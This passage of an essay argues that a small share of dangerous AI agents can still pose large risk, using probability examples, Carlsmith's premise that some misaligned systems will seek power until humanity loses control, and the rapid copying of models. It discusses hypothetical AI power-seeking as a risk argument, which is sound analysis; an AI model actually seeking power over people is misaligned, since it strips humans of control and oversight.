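The same concentration is a reason not to be reassured by the typical firm. For a given average, unequal chances make it more likely that at least one agent will act. Suppose ten of 1,000 independent agents have a 10 per cent chance each and the other 990 have none. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance that at least one acts is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 per cent. If one agent is certain to act and the others never would, that chance is 100 per cent. In both cases the typical agent is harmless, and a survey of a few dozen agents would probably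 miss the dangerous ones.

The argument for an AI catastrophe does not need most systems to be dangerous. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version, which Thorstad sets out before criticising it, assumes that "some" misaligned systems will seek power over people in high-impact ways, and that the problem will then grow until humanity has lost control. A finding that most acquisitive agents behave themselves contradicts the claim that acquisitive agents in general will seek power in this way, but it does not contradict Carlsmith's premise about "some" systems. If only a few are dangerous, the outcome depends on whether the others and the authorities can stop them.

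A bad disposition can also spread faster among AI agents than among companies. A reckless company that wants to grow has to hire people, build plants and win customers, which takes years and attracts attention. Developers can copy an AI model in a short time. If one of 20 models has a dangerous disposition and accounts for half of all copies in use, then 5 per cent of models but 50 per cent of agents have that disposition.
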